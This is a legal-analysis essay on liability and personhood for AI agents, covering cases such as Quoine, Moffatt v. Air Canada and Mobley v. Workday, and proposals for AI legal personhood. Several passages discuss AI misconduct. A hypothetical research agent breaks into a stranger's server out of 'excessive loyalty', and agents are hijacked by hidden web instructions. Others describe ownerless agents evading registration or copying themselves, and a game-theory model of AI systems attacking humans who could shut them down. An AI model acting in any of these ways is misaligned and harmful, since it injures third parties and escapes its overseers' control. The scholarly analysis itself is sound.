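If a program can't be a legal agent, an order placed by software might not bind anyone. US legislators addressed this problem through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under Section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by buying a book from a website.

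Contracts normally require an intention to be bound. According to the drafters' official comment, that intention comes from people's decisions to program and use the machine. For example, a carmaker that sets its computer to order parts when stocks run low has already decided to buy them.

Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comment calls it a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and makes its user generally responsible for the results. But the drafters wrote that programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and even devising new instructions for themselves. Courts could then, they wrote, interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognize such abilities.

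The drafters did not explain what should follow. A court could decide that learning systems still count as electronic agents, so their users remain bound, or that the reasoning about tools no longer fits, and look for a limit on what users must accept. The first reading suits the Act better, because the Act defines electronic agents by the absence of human review, and a modern AI agent plainly meets that condition. A federal law from 2000 gives judges more discretion. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound, a phrase it does not define.

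### Quoine and the programmer's state of mind

These statutes establish that software can form a contract, but not what happens when the contract is a mistake. A court normally asks what the parties knew, and in an automated sale they may have known nothing. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal answered this question for one kind of software.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing orders that kept the market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the number of standing orders on Quoine's exchange fell.

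B2C2, a trading firm, used software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on other orders. In case there were none, Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate at the time of the trades. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the thin order list that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was now Boonen's fallback price or very close to it. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

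Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had believed they were paying close to the market price. In Singapore, one side's mistake makes a contract void at common law only if the mistake concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knew about it. Nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were taking place.

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, therefore examined what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. He asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. Menon also took into account anything that Boonen, or anyone else running the program, learned before the trades. Otherwise a firm could notice an error and leave its software running to exploit it.

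Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he had not foreseen this chain of failures. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the price term. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Four of the five judges agreed, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, which seems a more natural question when the price is 250 times too high.

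The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. A judge can trace an odd price from such software back to the person who chose that price. An AI agent built on a language model may place different orders in response to the same request, at prices that perhaps nobody chose. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rules on mistake might apply to such systems.

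Part of the *Quoine* test could still apply. If a seller sees in its records that buyers' agents keep confusing grams with kilograms, and leaves its own agent running to profit from this, the seller knows of the mistake. If nobody looks at the records, there is no human knowledge to examine, so the buyer would have to rely on what the seller should have known. In Singapore, the buyer would also have to show that the seller behaved unconscionably.

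### Statements by chatbots and search engines

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare for two flights, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

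*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is famous for the idea that the airline's chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Those words are the tribunal member's summary of what Air Canada's argument amounted to, although *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes them to the airline. Air Canada had said that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and had not explained why.

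The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal agent. A company is generally liable for what its human representatives tell customers as part of their job, so calling the chatbot a representative would have made Air Canada's position worse. The airline needed the chatbot to be a separate person for whom it was not responsible. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

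Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision binds no other court. Rivers based it on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Under the same rule, a company that could show careful testing would have a better defence, but the chatbot's statements would still be treated as the company's own.

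According to Schneier, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI-written summaries it shows above its search results, because they were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly.

The ruling treats the summaries as Google's own statements, so the court did not need an agent to connect the company to the words. Ordinary search results differ because they point to other people's writing. Schneier compares the summaries to newspaper articles, since the software rewrites its sources and selects what to include. He thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands.

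In the United States, this classification would make it harder for Google to claim protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides, because the words would be Google's own. But Google could more easily claim the First Amendment's protection for speech, which Character Technologies struggled to do for its chatbot.

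### Mobley v. Workday

A company can be a legal agent even though its software can't, and *Mobley v. Workday* depends on that distinction. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

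Those laws apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But their definitions of "employer" include an employer's agents. He argues that the employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which carried it out with software. The alleged agent and defendant is the company, not its software.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but let the claim that it was an agent proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Akin notes in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* that she relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. Software that only sorts applications by an employer's criteria looks like the employer's tool, but if it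 recommends and rejects people on its own, its supplier looks more like a recruitment firm. Advertising how independently its AI works may therefore strengthen the case against a supplier that is sued.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim under the age discrimination law. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* explains that rejected applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. According to Chang, Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

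The case was still at a preliminary stage in the summer of 2026. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reported on 2 July that Lin had largely rejected Workday's latest request to dismiss amended claims. According to Duane Morris, that ruling was mainly procedural and concerned matters such as the claims' connection to California. No court had yet found that Workday was the employers' agent or that its software had discriminated against anyone.

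### Lior's comparison with an employee

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues that the law should treat AI systems like employees when they cause harm, without giving them rights or duties. She wants the people behind a system to be strictly liable because the system cannot pay compensation and its victims usually can't protect themselves from it. She argues that every other comparison, whether with products, animals or even slaves, also ends with a search for the human in control.

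Lior prefers strict liability to negligence partly because of its effect on how much people use AI. Suppose a delivery robot earns its operator $1 a trip and causes an average of $2 in injuries per trip, even when the operator takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful operator would owe nothing and would keep using the robot. Under strict liability, the operator would lose $1 a trip and would stop or find a safer robot.

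Employers are generally not liable for an employee's frolics, which are departures from work for the employee's own purposes, but Lior thinks AI systems don't have frolics. Unlike a human employee, who goes home and has interests of her own, an AI system is at work from the moment someone switches it on. Lior calls such systems "mono-purpose". She sees the danger as "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes extreme measures to complete its task, as in the break-in at the stranger's server. In her view, nothing an AI system does can fall outside the scope of its principal's liability.

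Lior finds it harder to identify the principal. She would decide this case by case, looking for the person best able to supervise and guide the system. If a shopping centre's guard robot runs over a child, the centre is probably the principal because it sets the patrol route and can monitor the robot. If the robot's designer knew of the fault and failed to send out an update, the designer is a principal too. If several people qualify, the victim could recover full damages from any of them.

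This complicates her comparison, because an employer controls how an employee works, whereas the customer of an AI agent often sets only the goal. That is more like hiring an independent contractor, such as a plumber, and customers are not usually liable for a contractor's carelessness. The developer has more influence over how the agent works, but does not assign the task.

Courts have faced a similar problem with employees on loan. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. Under the contract, the driver counted as the hirer's employee, and the hirer told him what to move. The House of Lords still held the authority liable, because the hirer could not tell him how to work the crane. An AI developer is in much the same position as the authority if its terms of use make the customer responsible for everything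 the agent does.

The comparison with employees is also incomplete, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an AI system owes no duties that it could breach. Lior accepts that the principal's liability would really be primary, not vicarious, and warns that some insurance policies may cover only vicarious liability. The comparison still gives a reason for strict liability, but most of the rules of vicarious liability no longer apply.

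Her claim that AI systems have no conflicts of interest is also too strong, because the developer has interests even if the software may not. A shopping agent could favour sellers who pay the developer, and its user might never find out. Kolt (2026) lists loyalty among the problems that AI agents raise, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make quick decisions in ways nobody can interpret. A customer with a disloyal agent can only stop using it, and can't threaten to fire it as an employer could a dishonest buyer.

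### The wrong chemicals

Suppose a laboratory needs 500 grams of a salt and its AI agent orders 500 kilograms. A human buyer would have lacked actual authority to order so much but might have had apparent authority, because the laboratory had put the buyer in charge of supplies. Since the AI agent is legally a tool, the supplier does not need to show either kind of authority. The order counts as the laboratory's own, as if someone there had mistyped the quantity.

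The result is usually the same, because contract law also protects only a supplier whose understanding was reasonable. If the laboratory has never bought more than a kilogram, the supplier has reason to suspect an error, and US courts can release the laboratory from the contract. If the supplier normally fills orders of that size without question, the laboratory will probably have to pay. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel some errors made when dealing with a website that gave no chance to correct them. But that rule covers the individual's own mistakes, and does not clearly extend to errors by the individual's software.

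An article in Communications of the ACM argues that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect users as well as the people they deal with. A user could then raise the usual defence of a principal, that the agent exceeded its authority. This would help if the program had bought something bizarre, such as a boat, but under present law a seller who found the order bizarre already could not safely rely on it.

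A human buyer who disobeys instructions can also owe the laboratory compensation. If the buyer is software, the laboratory can recover only from the developer, whose terms of use may exclude the claim. Visa and OpenAI plan to build agents that shop for their users, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the user did not want.

### Scope without private ends

The break-in is a wrong against a stranger, so the server's owner cannot rely on apparent authority. If courts treated the AI agent as an employee, the server's owner would have to show that the break-in was within the scope of the agent's work. Judges could measure scope by the agent's purpose, its instructions, or the risks of using it. The choice of test matters most if an outsider has hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

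| Test for scope | Agent breaks in to find the laboratory's measurements | Agent breaks in because of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Was it serving the principal's purpose? | Within scope | Probably outside |
| Did its instructions allow the act? | Outside | Outside |
| Is this a characteristic risk of using such an agent? | Within scope if the risk is well known | Within scope if the risk is well known |

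The Restatement's purpose test leads to Lior's conclusion. An agent with no ends of its own always serves someone else's, so the laboratory could never call the break-in a frolic. The nearest equivalent to a frolic is hijacking, because the agent then serves a stranger. Lior would treat the hacker as the principal in that case, but would usually hold the designer or manufacturer liable because hackers are hard to find and an ordinary operator can do little to stop them.

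The purpose test was a compromise designed for humans. It makes employers liable for what employees do as part of their work, but not for what they do in their private lives. An AI system has no private life, so the test no longer limits liability at all, and a customer who paid $20 for a research report could owe millions for an act by the system that nobody foresaw.

Looking at the instructions would protect that customer, but would leave many victims without compensation. Employers have long been liable for acts they had forbidden their staff to do. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but was still liable when a driver did so and caused an accident. If forbidding an act were enough to avoid liability, any employer could escape it by telling its staff to obey the law, and a developer could do the same with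 one line in the agent's instructions.

The risk test suits software best, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the dry dock where the ship was being repaired, and the dock partly sank. Although he was not serving any purpose of the Coast Guard, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable, because damage by sailors coming and going was a risk of keeping a crewed ship there. A court could ask whether unauthorised access is a normal risk of giving an AI agent a research task and an internet connection. The answer would depend on how often AI agents had done such things before, so the first victims of a new kind of misbehaviour would have the weakest claims.

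The law could also limit how much the laboratory owes, instead of which acts it is liable for. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a Roman rule of this kind for slaves who did business for their masters. A master was liable for the full amount of a deal he had ordered, but if the slave had only been managing a fund the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. A similar rule could limit the laboratory's liability for unwanted orders to the balance of the agent's payment account. It would fit the break-in less well, because the server's owner never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to check what was in the account. Roman law had a separate rule for damage to strangers, which let the master hand over the slave instead of paying, but the server's owner would gain little from receiving a copy of the software.

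## Legal personhood for AI systems

If an AI agent breaks into a server, the server's owner can't sue the agent, because it is a legal object rather than a legal person. A legislature could change that by declaring the agent a legal person, requiring it to hold money or insurance, and letting its victims sue it. Whether this would help victims is a separate question from whether an AI system could deserve legal protection for its own sake.

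### Fictional and natural persons

According to Alexander and colleagues, "giving rights" to AI systems can mean either of two things, because the law has two kinds of person. A company is a fictional person. "Fictional" comes from the Latin for "made" and does not mean imaginary, since companies are as real as money. Legislators create companies because they are useful, for instance in letting thousands of people invest in a business without risking their homes. A court can also dissolve a company, or disregard it and make the people behind it pay, which is called "piercing the corporate veil".

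A human being is a natural person. The law recognizes her as a person because she is human, so her right to life and her freedom from slavery do not depend on whether they are useful to anyone else, and no court can end her legal personhood.

Fictional legal persons act through people. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, heard a family's dispute over where to keep a Hindu idol. It treated the idol as a legal person with a stake in the outcome, and wanted a disinterested human being to represent it. Alexander and colleagues say that rivers with legal personhood work the same way, in that the legal person is an organisation with duties towards the river, and the river remains an object. A legislature could attach a company to an AI system on similar terms.

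Alexander and colleagues think an AI system could one day count as a natural person, because "natural" here means "not created by convention" rather than "not manufactured". Lawmakers would then have to consider what the system deserves, whereas for a fictional person, such as a company, they need only consider what suits everyone else. A company never develops into a natural person, so Alexander and colleagues warn against treating company-like status as a first step towards human-like rights.

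An AI system could have legal personhood without being protected from mistreatment, or the reverse. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they suffer. Animals do suffer, and the law protects them from cruelty while treating them as property. Alexander and colleagues call that treatment universal, which is slightly too strong, since a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, declared a chimpanzee named Cecilia a "non-human legal person" in 2016. A legislature that came to believe AI systems could suffer could forbid people to mistreat them without making them legal persons. A legislature that only wanted to give the server's owner a defendant to sue could make the system a legal person without taking any view on machine consciousness.

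### Personhood in parts

The New York judge in the chimpanzee case described legal status as "all-or-nothing". Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, disagrees in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). On the traditional definition, a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties. Kurki objects that lawyers do not use the term that way. They did not call animals or enslaved people legal persons, although cruelty laws arguably give animals rights, and enslaved people plainly had duties, since American slave states punished them for crimes.

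Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separable parts, which he calls incidents. Passive incidents, such as owning property or being protected from violence, require nothing of the holder. Active incidents include the power to make contracts and liability for one's own wrongs. Familiar legal persons hold different combinations of these incidents.

| Incident | Adult | Newborn | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
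| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making contracts | Yes | Only through a guardian | Yes, through its staff |
| Liability for wrongs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freedom from being owned | Yes | Yes | No: people buy and sell its shares |

Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and powers that can be granted separately. He distinguishes three reasons for granting AI systems parts of the bundle: that they matter for their own sake, that someone could hold them responsible, and that they would be useful in commerce. Each reason supports granting different parts. A trading program, for example, might need the power to make contracts but not protection from harm. If Kurki is right, a legislature could also let an AI system hold an account from which victims collect compensation, without granting it any other part of the bundle.

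Alexander and colleagues think the law becomes incoherent when it treats an entity as a person for some purposes but not others. Their main example is slavery, which treated people as persons in some respects and as things in others. But slavery was intolerable because enslaved people were natural persons, entitled to the full set of rights. Companies also have only some of the rights of a person (they cannot marry, for example), and this is widely accepted. The objection is therefore serious only for AI systems that deserve protection, and Alexander and colleagues agree with most scholars that today's systems should remain legal objects.

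### Solum's trustee

Lawrence Solum, a law professor, made the classic case for a limited kind of AI personhood in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, a person who manages property for someone else's benefit, such as money a parent has left to a child. In his scenario, the program first advises a human trustee, who later approves whatever it recommends. Finally, someone setting up a new trust wants to leave out the human trustee.

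The argument has three premises. The first is that a program could make competent decisions about investments and payments. The second is that a human who merely approves those decisions adds fees and a risk of theft but no judgement. The third is that the law requires a human trustee mainly so that someone can cover the trust's losses from bad management, which an insurer could do instead. If all three are true, there is little reason to require a human trustee.

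The first premise was speculative in 1992 and is now the easiest to accept. The second is weaker, because the human's judgement matters most in unusual cases, such as when the child falls ill and the trust's terms don't mention medical bills. Solum accepted that a program might handle such a case badly, and suggested limiting AI trustees to simple trusts or passing hard decisions to a human. The third premise covers compensation but not deterrence. A human trustee who steals can go to prison, while an insurance policy gives the program no reason to be careful. It may give the developer one if insurers charge more for programs that make expensive mistakes.

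Solum also imagined an AI system that claimed constitutional rights and argued that nobody could own it. He thought there would be good reason, apart from convenience, to treat such a system as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind. A language model's behaviour alone is poor evidence, because developers train it on human writing, in which people often plead for their freedom.

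### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" so that they would be responsible for compensating anyone they harmed. The request was part of a resolution on robots and civil law, which passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and had no legal force.

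According to the resolution, the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. Ordinary liability rules might then provide no way to identify who caused the harm, and the victim would not be compensated. An electronic person could compensate the victim if it had money of its own.

One problem with making a robot legally liable is that it has no money unless a person supplies it. The European Parliament's resolution separately proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund to provide that money. But an insurer or a fund can pay a victim directly, as motor insurers do without treating the car as a defendant. In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics urged the European Commission to reject legal personality for robots. By October 2020 the Parliament had reversed its position and said AI systems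 didn't need it. The European Union later classified software as a product instead.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known objection to legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person and choose its rights and duties, but they worry that owners would use robots to shield themselves from liability. An owner could assign a dangerous job to a robot, keep the profits, and tell victims to sue the robot. The robot might have no assets, and a judgment against it would not deter it.

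Some human organisations with legal personhood have left their creditors unpaid. The International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover the money from the member governments, because the Council was a separate legal person.

Defenders of electronic personhood can reply that companies create the same danger, and that the law controls it with insurance requirements, minimum capital and veil-piercing. This is a reasonable reply to Bryson and her co-authors, who object to a badly funded robot, but it is much less convincing if the usual controls don't work on AI.

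### Many entities, one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that proposals for AI legal personhood would not work without large changes. His paper treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

He starts by pointing out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the law requires each entity to hold capital in proportion to its business. An owner who splits one business equally among a hundred entities holds the same total as before, but someone harmed by one entity can recover only a hundredth of it. Human owners can do this too, and taxi owners have put one or two cars in each of many companies. But each of those companies still needed drivers, while an AI entity needs only another copy of the software.

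The second difficulty is that many entities will run on the same model. Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the accidents of a few. A defect in a shared model could cause accidents across all the entities that run on it at once. Only the developer can fix such a defect, and Zucca says that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the resulting harm.

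Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors, passing on most of the risk that borrowers will default. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5% of that risk, partly to give it a reason to check its borrowers. Zucca likens the AI developer to the bank, and the victims to investors who never agreed to the purchase and cannot work out what it is worth. He concludes that a developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would need to bear all the harm its defects cause.

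Ordinary capital rules do not create that incentive. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure expected only once in 500 years falls outside the calculation, so preventing it might not reduce the capital a company must hold.

Zucca does not reject AI personhood. He says limited liability could work if courts added together the liabilities of all entities under common control, and if developers paid for harm from defects in their models and held capital for that purpose. These conditions address the concern that owners and developers could use an AI entity to avoid liability, but they also remove most of the reason to create one, because the owner and developer would have to pay anyway and the entity would mainly serve to keep accounts.

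### The AI system as copyright infringer

Michael Goodyear's 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?", proposes a much smaller grant of personhood, under which an AI system would be a legal person for the purpose of infringing copyright.

Goodyear imagines Shane, a student who asks Claude for a love song for his boyfriend and posts a recording on YouTube. Neither of them realizes that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Ignorance is no defence to copyright infringement, so Shane could owe damages. Goodyear thinks this is unfair to Shane, and that it would be equally unfair to blame the developer, who had tried to prevent such outputs.

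Goodyear's first premise is about volition, which US courts use to decide which of several people caused a machine to copy something. When a viewer records a television programme through a remote service, the viewer, who in effect "presses the button", is the infringer if anyone is. His second premise is that neither the user nor the developer of a generative model usually chooses the infringing words. He relies here on the US Copyright Office, which refuses to register AI output because the user does not control its expression. He argues that the system itself determines the expression, so it should be the direct infringer.

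The AI system would not pay anything. In US law, a person can be secondarily liable for helping with infringement only if there is a direct infringer, and Goodyear's fiction treats the AI system as one. A developer would become liable if it learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, and did not change the system to stop it happening again. Goodyear calls this rule "notice-and-revision". Developers and users who encouraged infringement would also be liable.

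The comparison with authorship is the weak point of the argument. Someone who photocopies a novel contributes no expression and still infringes, so a user's lack of control over the words cannot by itself rule out infringement. Courts have also found AI providers liable without the fiction of AI personhood. Goodyear himself notes that the Guangzhou Internet Court held a provider liable in 2024 for pictures of the superhero Ultraman, and the Munich court held OpenAI liable over song lyrics in 2025.

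*AI and Copyright Law*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025, includes replies from two professors. One, who teaches management at New York University, would keep the user responsible, arguing that nobody sues a photocopier and that the user, Shane, could have run the lyrics through plagiarism software before posting them. This approach works for text that a user publishes, but it puts the burden on the person who knows least about what the model memorised.

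The other, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the artificial person a "conceptual scarecrow". Companies are legal persons so that people can pool resources, but an AI infringer would have no money to pool and no behaviour for the law to deter. It would exist only to restrict developers' liability to the notice-and-revision rule. The Texas professor thinks that rule is too lenient, because developers can reduce infringement across a whole system through its initial design. Making them pay for every infringing output would be too harsh, since a developer receives only part of its system's benefit to society and would block many harmless uses to protect itself. The professor prefers a negligence rule, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions in design.

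The European Parliament's proposal is better than Goodyear's. The Parliament wanted to create an electronic person so that victims would have somebody to sue, while Goodyear wants an artificial person so that copyright owners will usually be unable to sue the developer directly. He could defend that limit on developers' liability openly, without calling the software a person.

### Agents without an owner

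All these proposals assume that someone is responsible for the AI system. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors address cases where nobody can find that person or no such person exists. They cite an attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) gives the abstract of their paper, posted in December.

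One proposal classifies AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs and wolves, by how dangerous they were and how closely they were tied to an owner. A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. The Charter of the Forest of 1217 required large dogs near the king's deer to have three claws cut from the forefoot, and fined owners who had not complied.

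Boddy and his co-authors propose a "digital collar" for agents that have an owner. This identification system would show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. If the research agent had a collar, the server's owner could at least trace it to the laboratory. The agent would remain an object, and ordinary liability law would apply.

One proposal for agents with no identifiable owner is incorporation. The agent would register, receive a legal identity, and need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Proponents expect some of these "wild" agents to incorporate because network restrictions would otherwise shut them out, and call the result "self-domestication".

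This is the strongest practical case for AI personhood, because no owner is available to pay instead. But it depends on the network restrictions working. An agent that can break into a company's server may be able to get online without registering, and agents that do so are likely to be the dangerous ones. If a registered agent copies itself to another machine, the law must also decide whether one policy covers both copies. An owner who wanted limited liability could hide, let the agent register as ownerless, and collect its earnings privately. A court that discovered this could hold the owner liable, but the scheme is meant for cases where investigators have already failed to find an owner.

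### Rights as a bargain

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights as a way to protect people from AI systems. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) assumes that developers may build systems that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. Because such a system would be property, people could switch it off or retrain it whenever they liked, and the system would expect this. Each side would then have a reason to disable the other first, even though both would prefer peace.

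Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented, with the human result first in each pair.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each.

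Salib and Goldstein would make peace more valuable to both sides by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade, and each completed deal would give both sides a reason to preserve the relationship for the next one. If trade adds 4 points to each side's score for peace, that score rises from 3 to 7, while a surprise attack still scores 5. They argue that a bare promise not to switch systems off would do less, because people would gain nothing by keeping it.

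Trade makes peace possible in this model but does not guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an attacker. The argument also depends on the gains from trade staying larger than the gains from conquest. That condition is most likely to fail with a system that can do almost everything better than people, which is the kind people have most reason to fear. By then, property rights would have helped it accumulate resources.

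The proposal could also help victims, because a system with rights would have duties, as well as property that a court could take. Bryson and her co-authors doubt that legal penalties could restrain a machine. That is plausible for a delivery robot whose software takes no account of courts. But if Salib and Goldstein are right about future systems, money would help those systems pursue their goals, so the threat of losing it could influence them. Neither side's view depends on the systems being conscious.

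### State bans

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI systems before any court could grant it. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah followed with House Bill 249, which the governor signed on 20 March 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024).

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for artificial intelligence. This wording covers both fictional persons, which the law creates, and natural persons, which it acknowledges. The ban also applies to land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, because AI was not the main target. Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* describes the bill as a response to that movement, whose activists wanted the law to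 recognize that the Great Salt Lake has a right to exist. The bill passed the state's House of Representatives by 58 votes to 11.

The act defines personhood as having any legal rights or duties, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024), which campaigns for animals. Under that definition, the ban would stop Utah from assigning even one item in Kurki's bundle, such as a duty to compensate victims. The group later sued to overturn the law, arguing that it takes away the courts' power to decide legal questions for themselves.

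Utah's list of entities barred from legal personhood leaves out corporations, as the Nonhuman Rights Project points out. A company whose decisions come from software is still a company, so the ban probably does not affect it. Utah has even made such companies easier to form by letting decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register with limited liability since January 2024. A DAO's rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its members usually vote with digital tokens.

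Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property, marrying or managing companies, and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. The rule about responsibility is needed because denying AI systems personhood does not decide who pays for that harm. The rule does not depend on the declaration about sentience, and would work equally well if AI systems turned out to be sentient.

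### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government has moved in the opposite direction. In late May 2026 it sent Congress a new companies law, and on 4 June President Javier Milei promoted it in the Financial Times as a home for companies run by AI agents. Human shareholders would be optional. Milei compared the law to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, in the Buenos Aires Herald, reported that when the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected, Milei answered that "giving legal personhood to AI agents" would make them easier to regulate.

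The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is less radical than that. It opens by defining a company as something that "one or more persons" form by agreeing to contribute to it. The part on DAOs requires human administrators and a promoter, the person who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at that stage. Stanciuc (2026) emphasises the promoter requirement in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. The company would be the legal person, and the software would remain an object, as it is in Utah.

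A victim could claim against the company's assets for harm caused by its software, and an administrator would be liable for deliberate harm, abuse of power or breaking the law. The promoter's liability ends once the company has registered, so the promoter would not be liable if the company's agent broke into a server a year later. If the assets ran out and the administrator had done nothing wrong, the victim would bear the remaining loss. Diario Judicial's *¿Quién responde cuando una sociedad automatizada daña?* (2026) identifies the further problem of proving what a company intended when no human operates it.

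The limited liability in Argentina's draft corporate law would protect human investors, as Milei's own example shows. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a US court found that a DAO could be a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership is personally liable for all its debts, so the people at risk in that case were the human investors.

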